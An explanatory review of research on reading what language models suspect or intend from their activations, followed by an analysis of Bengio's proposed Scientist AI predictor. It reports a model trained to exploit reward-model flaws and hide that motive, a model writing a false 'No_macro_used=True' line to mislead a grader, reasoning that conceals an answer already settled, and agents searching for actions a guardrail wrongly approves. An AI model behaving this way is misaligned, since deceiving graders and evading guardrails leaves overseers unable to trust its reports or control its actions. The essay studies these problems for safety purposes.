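The reconstructor turns text into activations, so researchers can edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour follows. Let ĥ₁ be the activation rebuilt from the original explanation and ĥ₂ the one rebuilt from the edited version. Their difference, Δ = ĥ₂ − ĥ₁, gives a direction in which to push the model's real activation:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

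where α sets the strength of the push.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and explanations of its activation at the line break already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, then pushed the activation in the corresponding direction. With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

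Another experiment avoids the objection that the push simply made the word "mouse" more likely. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although it always gave an odd one without the formula. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation for the last character of the formula's tag and pushed the activation at that token. This produced odd answers more often than a random push of the same kind did, even though the edit didn't name any odd number.

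Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief that came before the choice of number. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the push works like an extra instruction that even numbers carry a penalty. On either reading, the edited content affected Claude's choice, which a good rebuilding score could not establish. However, the effect is fragile. The researchers could not reproduce Claude's original preference for even numbers through Anthropic's public interface, and small changes to the prompt altered it.

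### Invented details

Explanations often contain plainly false statements about the text. For a passage about Korean history, the verbaliser named a historical source that was not in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were right more often than those about specific details, and that statements recurring at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting true statements harmed the rebuilding more than deleting false ones.

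Lek and colleagues found higher rates in the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models, where the source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the statements. When the researchers trained three autoencoders themselves, unsupported statements became more common as the rebuilding improved. The explanations were still useful, because another model given only an explanation could pick the text's real continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

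In one of their examples, the source text gives a performer's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveys that the text is about somebody's real name, but it gets the name wrong, giving "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

An activation can contain things that aren't in the text, so an unsupported statement isn't necessarily an error. For example, an activation can contain a plan to end a line with "rabbit" when the text stops before the rhyme. But Dingeto's results suggest that specific details contribute little to the rebuilding. He changed 1,517 specific statements one at a time and found that the rebuilding clearly depended on only about 2% of them. That figure is a lower bound, because his test often missed information that he knew was present.

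Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise people to look for recurring themes in the explanations, treat them as hypotheses and check them by other means. This worked when an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Explanations repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, and the researchers then found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

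Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are missing where people most need them. Researchers can search training data for mistranslations, but they have no record of whether a released model suspects it is being tested or has a hidden goal. Šekrst and Geld propose reporting what identifies an activation separately from claims about what it does, and testing a sample of those claims by changing the activation.

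### The choice of layer and the verbaliser's own knowledge

Each autoencoder reads a single layer, and the choice of layer can affect what it finds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that developers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide this motive. Without access to the training data, an automated auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts using an autoencoder that read a layer just before the middle of the network, compared with under 3% using other tools. The output of an autoencoder that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the model's odd habits, but not the motive that connected them.

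An explanation that doesn't mention a suspicion is therefore weak evidence that the model has none. The researchers acknowledge this sensitivity, and it may also explain why their edits to the couplet only partly worked. Replacing the activation outright had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier work had found the planning.

The verbaliser may also add its own guesses, because it is a complete language model and could infer the rest from a hint in an activation. In the test with the hidden motive, the verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, which had already been trained on invented documents about the flaws. It might have recalled those documents instead of getting the information from the activation.

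Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that the verbaliser receives only one activation, which should limit what it can infer. By contrast, they say, if Claude were asked afterwards whether a conversation was a test, it could look over the whole conversation and reach a new conclusion, or answer dishonestly. They call the verbaliser's advantage speculative and did not measure how much the verbaliser adds. Other researchers have had some success with narrower uses. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described how activations differ between models that keep a secret word and the original models, and recovered the word in most cases.

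### Leaving something out

If the explanations are right, Claude suspected it was being tested and didn't mention this in its written output, but wrote nothing that contradicted it. A model that reasons before answering can also leave out a simpler fact, that it has already settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, as they answered multiple-choice questions.

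The researchers stopped each model's reasoning at many points and predicted its final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations so far, used a prompt that forced the model to answer immediately, and gave another language model only the written reasoning. This second model could decline to predict if the text did not yet indicate an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate long before the reader was. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe was over 90% confident of R1's final answer from the start. On 215 of 522 questions, the probe's confidence in R1's answer stayed at 90% or more throughout.

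On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1's written reasoning kept pace with its activations. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the reader's did. For R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so a noticeable gap remained on the harder questions.

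The evidence fits a less dramatic explanation than the pretence that "theater" suggests. Training mainly rewards these models for correct answers, not for announcing when they have reached one, and a person who is confident of an answer may still check it. Signs of reconsidering were also less than half as common in R1's consistently confident responses. Stopping R1 once the probe was 95% confident and using the probe's answer saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy.

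An answer that a probe can read is also not necessarily a decision, because of limits that all probes share. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates signals of the final answer from signals of the option a model is about to mention. On one of the paper's tasks, the written reasoning clearly mattered, as Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.8% when it answered directly, no better than chance, and 51.1% when it reasoned first.

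### Misdescribing a process

A model can also describe its own working incorrectly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the size of the sum, while a parallel path works out its last digit. An estimate in the low nineties and a last digit of 5 give 95. But when someone asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

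Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, and separately learned to do arithmetic as training adjusted its network until the answers were right. Nothing required the explanation to match the calculation. The tracing method captures only part of what the network computes, so it cannot rule out that Claude also carries digits somewhere else in the network, but the paths it found are quite different from the method Claude described.

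Claude can make this error without knowing better. Its explanation describes a correct way to add the numbers, and nobody has found a more accurate account in its activations that it withheld. People make similar mistakes. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and the researchers then secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants failed to notice and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

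Written reasoning can contain the same kind of error. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could often predict from a model's activations whether it would use a tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the direction for this decision reversed between 7% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model and the test. The model's reasoning then often justified the new choice, with no sign of the push that had caused it.

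### Stating what the model holds false

A false statement is more serious if the model represents it as false while writing it. Staying silent about a suspected test doesn't meet this standard, but denying the suspicion when asked would, if the model still had it. Showing this requires evidence of what the model represented as true when it wrote the statement, as well as evidence that the statement was untrue.

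Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case that looks like this but probably isn't. They asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492. Claude reported the correct answer, 491, and did not mention the discrepancy. Explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. A separate analysis of the network showed that Claude had worked out 491 before it used the tool and relied on that result more than on the tool's, so it seems to have reported the answer it believed. The researchers interpreted the mentions of deception as a sign that Claude had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to mislead anyone.

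The best candidate comes from Claude Mythos Preview during training. Its instructions prohibited macros (short commands that stand for longer ones), but it wrote a script that used one and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top. Explanations of the activations described this false line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. Because the line came before the macro, its falsity alone doesn't show that the model already intended to use one when it wrote the line. The evidence for that intention is in the explanations. The researchers could edit the explanations, as they did with the reward for even numbers, to remove the grader and see whether the false line disappears, but they report no such experiment on Mythos Preview.

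## Scientist AI: a predictor trained without a stake in outcomes

The studies of Claude show how hard it is to establish what a finished model suspects or intends. Another approach is to train a predictor so that it never develops an incentive to distort its reports. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, as an alternative to AI agents that plan and act on their own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out a formal safety argument for the central part of Scientist AI, a predictor that reads a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

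Bengio and colleagues think today's language models can pick up unintended goals. Learning to predict human text may teach a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and preference training rewards it for the effect its answers have on people. A Scientist AI would be "disinterested", meaning that it could forecast that somebody will lie or that a plan will cause harm, but its training would give it no stake in whether those things happen.

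The design has three stages. First, a program rewrites the training text so that each item records either that someone made a claim or that something is a fact. Second, training moves the predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a set of starting assumptions and the data. Finally, a separate layer of code selects which predictions to release.

### Claims and facts as separate kinds of data

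The Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. A base model would learn to predict that sentence, whereas a Scientist AI would train on the true statement that the Society's website made this claim in 2025.

Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act. They treat most text this way and reserve the factual form for direct measurements, the outputs of programs, and proved statements. The factual form can also express hypotheses. The predictor must give a probability to "the Earth is flat", for example, even if nobody has told it whether the statement is true.

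A component called the Explainer connects the two kinds of statement. When the data include a record of somebody making a claim, the Explainer must propose that the claim is true as one possible explanation. It also proposes others, such as that the speaker was copying someone else. The predictor gives each explanation a probability, and training favours the explanations that best account for all the data.

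Suppose the predictor starts with a 50% belief that the Earth is flat, then sees 20 websites claim that it is. A website judging for itself would make this claim 60% of the time if the Earth were flat and 20% if it were round. Each independent claim therefore triples the odds, and 20 of them multiply the odds by about 3.5 billion. But the websites may all have copied a single source, in which case they will always agree with one another.

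| How the websites decide | Chance that all 20 make the claim if the Earth is flat | Chance if it is round |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 95 trillion |
| By copying one source | 60% | 20% |

If copying and independent judgement seemed equally likely beforehand, the agreement makes copying far more likely. The 20 claims therefore count as roughly one, and the probability of a flat Earth rises only to 75%. If the data also include a satellite measurement that is 1,000 times as likely on a round Earth, that probability falls to 0.3%. A predictor that treated the claims as independent would still put the odds at over three million to one in favour of a flat Earth.

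Bengio gave much the same account in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. No matter how many people say that the Earth is flat, the best explanation may be that they belong to a group with a shared false belief. A user could then ask whether the Flat Earth Society would say that the Earth is flat, ask separately whether the Earth is flat, and get opposite answers.

This works only if the factual form comes to mean what people intend. "X is true" could instead mean "well-informed people say X", which is how the human simulator in the vault would answer. Bengio and colleagues reply that an unintended meaning would have to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements as well as the claims themselves, which should make it a more complicated explanation than the truth.

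That reply is convincing for the shape of the Earth, because it affects satellites as well as websites, but less so for people's motives or disputed history, where the data contain little except claims. In those cases, "what a well-informed person would say" might explain the records as well as the facts would. Bengio and colleagues list this as an assumption to test, for example with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a claim or a fact.

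The paper also states what the marking program must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. The program would have to decide, for instance, whether a published drug trial is a measurement or a claim by its authors. When unsure, it should choose "claim", because a Bayesian who accepts a false statement as certain can't come to doubt it later.

### The target of training

Let P₀ be the prior, the starting probabilities over possible causal models of the world, with simpler models more likely. Let D be the training data. The correct answer to a question y in a context x is then

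P(y | x, D),

the prior's probability for y once it takes both x and D into account. Bengio and colleagues require a loss that is zero only if the predictor gives this answer to every question. They call such a predictor honest, because its answers depend on evidence and not on what anyone will do with them.

No computer can calculate this posterior exactly for statements about the whole world, so the predictor has to approximate it. For a hard question, the Explainer suggests several sets of intermediate statements, like steps in an argument, and the system averages the predictor's answers over them. Bengio and colleagues prove that as training continues, it becomes rare for the predictor to be confident when the posterior is not. However, the proof assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior, so it doesn't show that any practical training method would make it converge.

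### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A strictly proper scoring rule rewards an honest report only if the report does not affect the outcome. Suppose a forecast of a fuel shortage makes people fill their tanks, so that a report of r makes the probability of a shortage 0.2 + 0.6r. The only accurate report is 50%, which is called a fixed point because reporting it makes the probability 50%.

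Writing p for the resulting probability, the expected squared error is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = 0.2 + 0.2r − 0.2r².

| Report | Resulting probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The accurate report has the highest expected error. This error is the sum of p(1 − p), which measures how unpredictable the event is, and (r − p)², which measures how inaccurate the report is. Reporting 0% instead of 50% raises the second term by 0.04 but lowers the first by 0.09, because a shortage with a 20% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance.

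Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem in general. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where only one report would be accurate but a different report scores better. For events with two outcomes, it is possible to design a rule that keeps the inaccuracy as small as desired. But such a rule makes accuracy matter enormously more at some probabilities than at others, so it is impractical. With three or more outcomes, no rule can keep the inaccuracy arbitrarily small.

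Their example of a bank run shows how serious the consequences could be. A newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, and readers who see the forecast decide whether to withdraw their money. A forecast of r makes the chance of a run

r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are accurate, but a forecast of 100% has the lowest expected squared error. It causes a run 94.6% of the time, so its expected error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the accurate forecast of 10%. A predictor with no stake in the banks could therefore improve its score by starting a run.

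Oesterheld and colleagues show that the incentive disappears if training holds the outcome's probability fixed while it adjusts the report. In the fuel example, a report of 0% produces a 20% chance of a shortage, so the next report is 20%. That produces a 32% chance, and the reports keep rising towards 50%. In the bank example, this procedure ends at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above. The forecast is accurate either way, but the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

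Bengio and colleagues instead split the work between a predictor and a release layer. The predictor estimates how likely the event is if the system releases the forecast q. It treats the release as an outside intervention, and no training signal flows back through the released forecast. The release layer then searches for a q that equals the predictor's estimate. For the fuel shortage, the predictor's estimate would be 0.2 + 0.6q, so the layer would release 50%.

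### Consequence-invariant training

Scientist AI's training must never favour one predictor over another because of what happens when people use its predictions. Bengio and colleagues call such training consequence-invariant. This rule covers the loss, the updates to the network and the choice of which saved version to keep. The data stay fixed during training, and developers may add the results of released predictions only as ordinary records for a later training run.

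This excludes preference training and less obvious feedback, such as trying several versions and keeping the one with the lowest error on real events. In the bank example, that would be the version whose report starts a run. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own reports, but training doesn't reward it for causing the effects that suit it.

Applied strictly, the rule would also limit business decisions. A company that keeps the predictors its customers like and drops the rest is selecting predictors by their consequences, even though those consequences appear nowhere in the training code.

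Rewarding accuracy would not prevent a predictor from steering events. Bengio and colleagues describe a point that moves one step left or right along a number line. If the predictor forecasts a step to the right with a probability between 25% and 75%, that forecast becomes the actual probability. The predictor could therefore bring the point to +10 by forecasting 75% when the point is to the left of +10 and 25% when it is to the right, and all its forecasts would be accurate. Training on the resulting steps would even encourage this, since the expected squared error is 0.19 for a forecast of 75% and 0.25 for one of 50%.

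To rule out such steering, they give a second, more formal definition based on symmetry. Suppose two possible futures share the same past and have equal prior probability. If we swap the two futures wherever they appear, each predictor becomes its mirror image. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats every predictor and its mirror image alike. In the number-line example, such training can't favour a predictor that heads for +10 over one that heads for −10.

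A predictor that is its own mirror image can't bring the point to +10 from every position on the line. It can still bring it to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The rule also applies to the training process, so ordinary errors may leave a trained predictor without the symmetry. How much protection this gives in the real world depends on how many such symmetries exist there. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. They also admit that the formal property is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

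### A bound on dangerous predictors

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, and Bengio and colleagues try to limit the chance of this. For a harmful event H, such as an AI escaping human oversight, they count a predictor as dangerous if releasing its answers through the safety checks would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with releasing nothing.

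They then sort all possible predictors into bands with similar losses. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band among randomly initialised networks, and let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. At every step of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most C × R, so the average over all the bands is also at most C × R. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous before training, and training multiplied that share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

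Nobody has measured R or C, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be calculated directly in practice. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, says in its statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the chance of training a dangerous system is "extremely small" under the paper's conditions. The theorem doesn't establish this by itself, because the claim depends on separate arguments that R and C are small.

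The argument about R is that serious harm requires many errors that work together. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor checking a mental-health chatbot's messages before they reach users. To cause severe harm to 100 people, it might have to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that would make all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

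As for C, consequence-invariant training has no signal that points towards harm. It might produce a dangerous predictor by chance, but not reliably. It could increase the share of dangerous predictors only if they happened to have a trait in common that training favours for other reasons.

They use the same reasoning to answer the worry that a network might develop a hidden goal that nobody rewarded. To pursue such a goal, the network would have to depart from the posterior repeatedly and in a coordinated way. The loss penalises departures, and few predictors with the same loss should have the particular pattern of departures that serves the goal.

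### Ten thousand errors from one cause

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the argument for a small R. Bengio and colleagues use it only as an illustration, and their theorem does not require it. But without it, there is little reason to expect R to be nearly that small, because a single flaw can make a network fail on many questions.

The small model Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every logic question and so accepted 600 invalid conclusions. These errors had one main cause, the model's bias towards YES. If they had been independent, each with a 1% chance, the probability of all 600 would have been 10 to the power of −1,200. Errors about the chatbot's messages could also share a cause. If one predictor in 1,000 classified flattery as harmless, at least one in 1,000 might approve all 10,000 messages.

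A predictor whose errors share a cause would have no hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues exclude "honest but uncoordinated mistakes" from their argument, but errors with a shared cause have coordinated effects even though nobody intended them. By the paper's definition, the predictor is dangerous if these errors lead to enough harm, and in that case it counts towards R.

Training on questions about harm should make these flaws less common. The design requires the loss to give such questions some weight, so a predictor that misjudged them all would have a higher loss. But R is the largest dangerous share in any band, including bands with a high loss, so a large share in one band is enough to make the bound useless. An appendix to the paper avoids this problem by giving a separate bound for each band. According to the same appendix, dangerous predictors may be much more common if the harmful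 errors barely affect the loss.

Even an untrained network may be a poor starting point. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting with predictions near 50%, so that the predictor doesn't overlook a harm by giving it a very low probability. However, the safety check in their theorem compares the chance of harm with and without a release. If the predictor gives 50% in both cases, the difference is zero, and the check would approve every message from the chatbot at any threshold above zero.

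Researchers could show that R is large by training many networks, searching each loss band for dangerous predictors and finding some, but finding none would not show that R is small. The search would be hardest among the low-loss predictors that people would want to use, because a randomly initialised network almost never has a low loss.

### When the posterior is wrong

Even a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly is guaranteed to be safe only according to the posterior's estimates of harm. If nothing in the data suggests that a new chemical is toxic, the posterior may assign a low probability to harm, and a predictor that recommends the chemical won't count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee concerns whether the predictor matches the posterior, and they leave open whether the posterior accounts for the hazards that matter.

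The argument also depends on the assumption that nobody has designed the prior or selected the data to push the posterior towards harm. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, such as someone asking an honest predictor how to carry out an attack. It also doesn't cover several predictors that interact, or agents that developers build on top of a predictor.

Another remaining problem is that the network's activations could contain knowledge that never appears in a statement. The Explainer does have to put its hypotheses into words, and the predictor has to give each one a probability, so a hidden reason would have to survive many consistency checks. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about an earlier version of the design, Bengio (2025) accepted that such a system might withhold knowledge but argued that it would not lie. The vault's owner would still be disappointed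 by a predictor that is unsure about the diamond when its activations contain the answer.

### Preferences in the release layer

The release layer explicitly uses preferences. Part of this layer, the guardrail, uses the predictor to estimate how likely H is if an answer is released and if it is withheld. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by a threshold or more.

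Somebody has to choose the threshold, the measure of risk and H, and each choice affects which answers the guardrail blocks. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% increases the log-odds by 0.69, while one that raises it from 50% to 50.1% increases them by 0.004. A guardrail with a log-odds threshold of 0.1 would block the first answer and release the second, although both raise the chance of harm by 0.1 percentage points.

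Small risks can also add up. If 100 answers each increase the log-odds of harm by 0.05, the guardrail releases them all. If their effects accumulate, the total increase is 5, which raises a 0.1% chance of harm to 13%. Bengio and colleagues therefore must also assume that even an ideal predictor's released answers keep the total risk within the limit. They suggest giving the system a fixed risk budget to divide among its answers.

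When several forecasts are accurate, the layer also has to choose one. In the bank example, it may release 10% instead of 90% because its rule favors the bank's survival. This steers events as surely as a scheming predictor would, but people can read the rule and change it. Withholding an answer isn't always safe, for example when a doctor needs one in an emergency, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a different analysis.

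Keeping preferences out of training and applying them afterwards is the strategy that Gans's separation theorem supports for classifiers. The separation here is incomplete, though, because the loss must give weight to questions about H. This weighting doesn't change the posterior that training aims for, but because the network has limited capacity, the developers' idea of harm will affect which distinctions it learns well.

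### Criticism from outside

The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* criticises the general plan, arguing that a system asked how to cure cancer might describe steps that include building an AI agent to do it. The predictor could give this answer without having a goal. A guardrail could withhold the answer, but only if it detected the danger and H covered that danger.

The post also argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting, because a correlation is compatible with several causal explanations. This is a fair objection to learning from passive observation alone, but a Scientist AI would also read the results of experiments that people have done, and a randomised trial supports a causal conclusion even for a reader who didn't run it. The objection is stronger where nobody has done the relevant experiment yet. Bengio and colleagues would let the release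 layer, or people, run searches and gather new data, so the system as a whole could still investigate.

A third objection is that training on human text brings back the human characters that the design tries to avoid. The predictor would have to model such characters to predict what people say, and Bengio and colleagues claim that one could recover ordinary next-word predictions from it. Someone could therefore build a manipulative chatbot by repeatedly asking it what a manipulative person would say next. Marking claims and facts separates the character's words from the predictor's own answers, but the predictor can still be used to produce the character.

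Someone can also easily turn an honest predictor into an agent by asking how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then taking the action with the highest probability. When 80,000 Hours raised this with Bengio, he said that he now plans to build agents in roughly this way. He also warned that a clever agent may search for actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, much as people search for prompts that get around a chatbot's rules. If the guardrail missed one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that tried 10,000 harmful actions at random would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

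Bengio answers that the predictor should also estimate how far to trust each of its probabilities, so that it can reject questions it can't judge reliably. This would help only if those estimates stayed accurate when an agent systematically searched for the predictor's errors. The safety bound concerns what training produces by accident, so it doesn't settle whether the estimates would withstand such a search.

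### No working prototype yet

In his summary of the interview, the host, Wiblin, notes that critics also doubt the approach would be as solid in practice as on paper and worry that it will arrive too late to matter. Nobody can yet directly test how solid it would be in practice. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed theoretical work, a non-technical overview and an experiment on whether existing language models notice changes to their activations, but no trained Scientist AI.

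Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published that month, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The predictor's first use would be to check what other companies' AI systems do and block any action whose risk of harm exceeds a threshold.

The full design requires training a predictor from scratch, because a pretrained language model has already learned from unmarked text. A first test that needs less compute would be to train an existing language model further on marked data with the new loss, then compare its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models. Bengio and colleagues suggest this experiment but have not reported running it.
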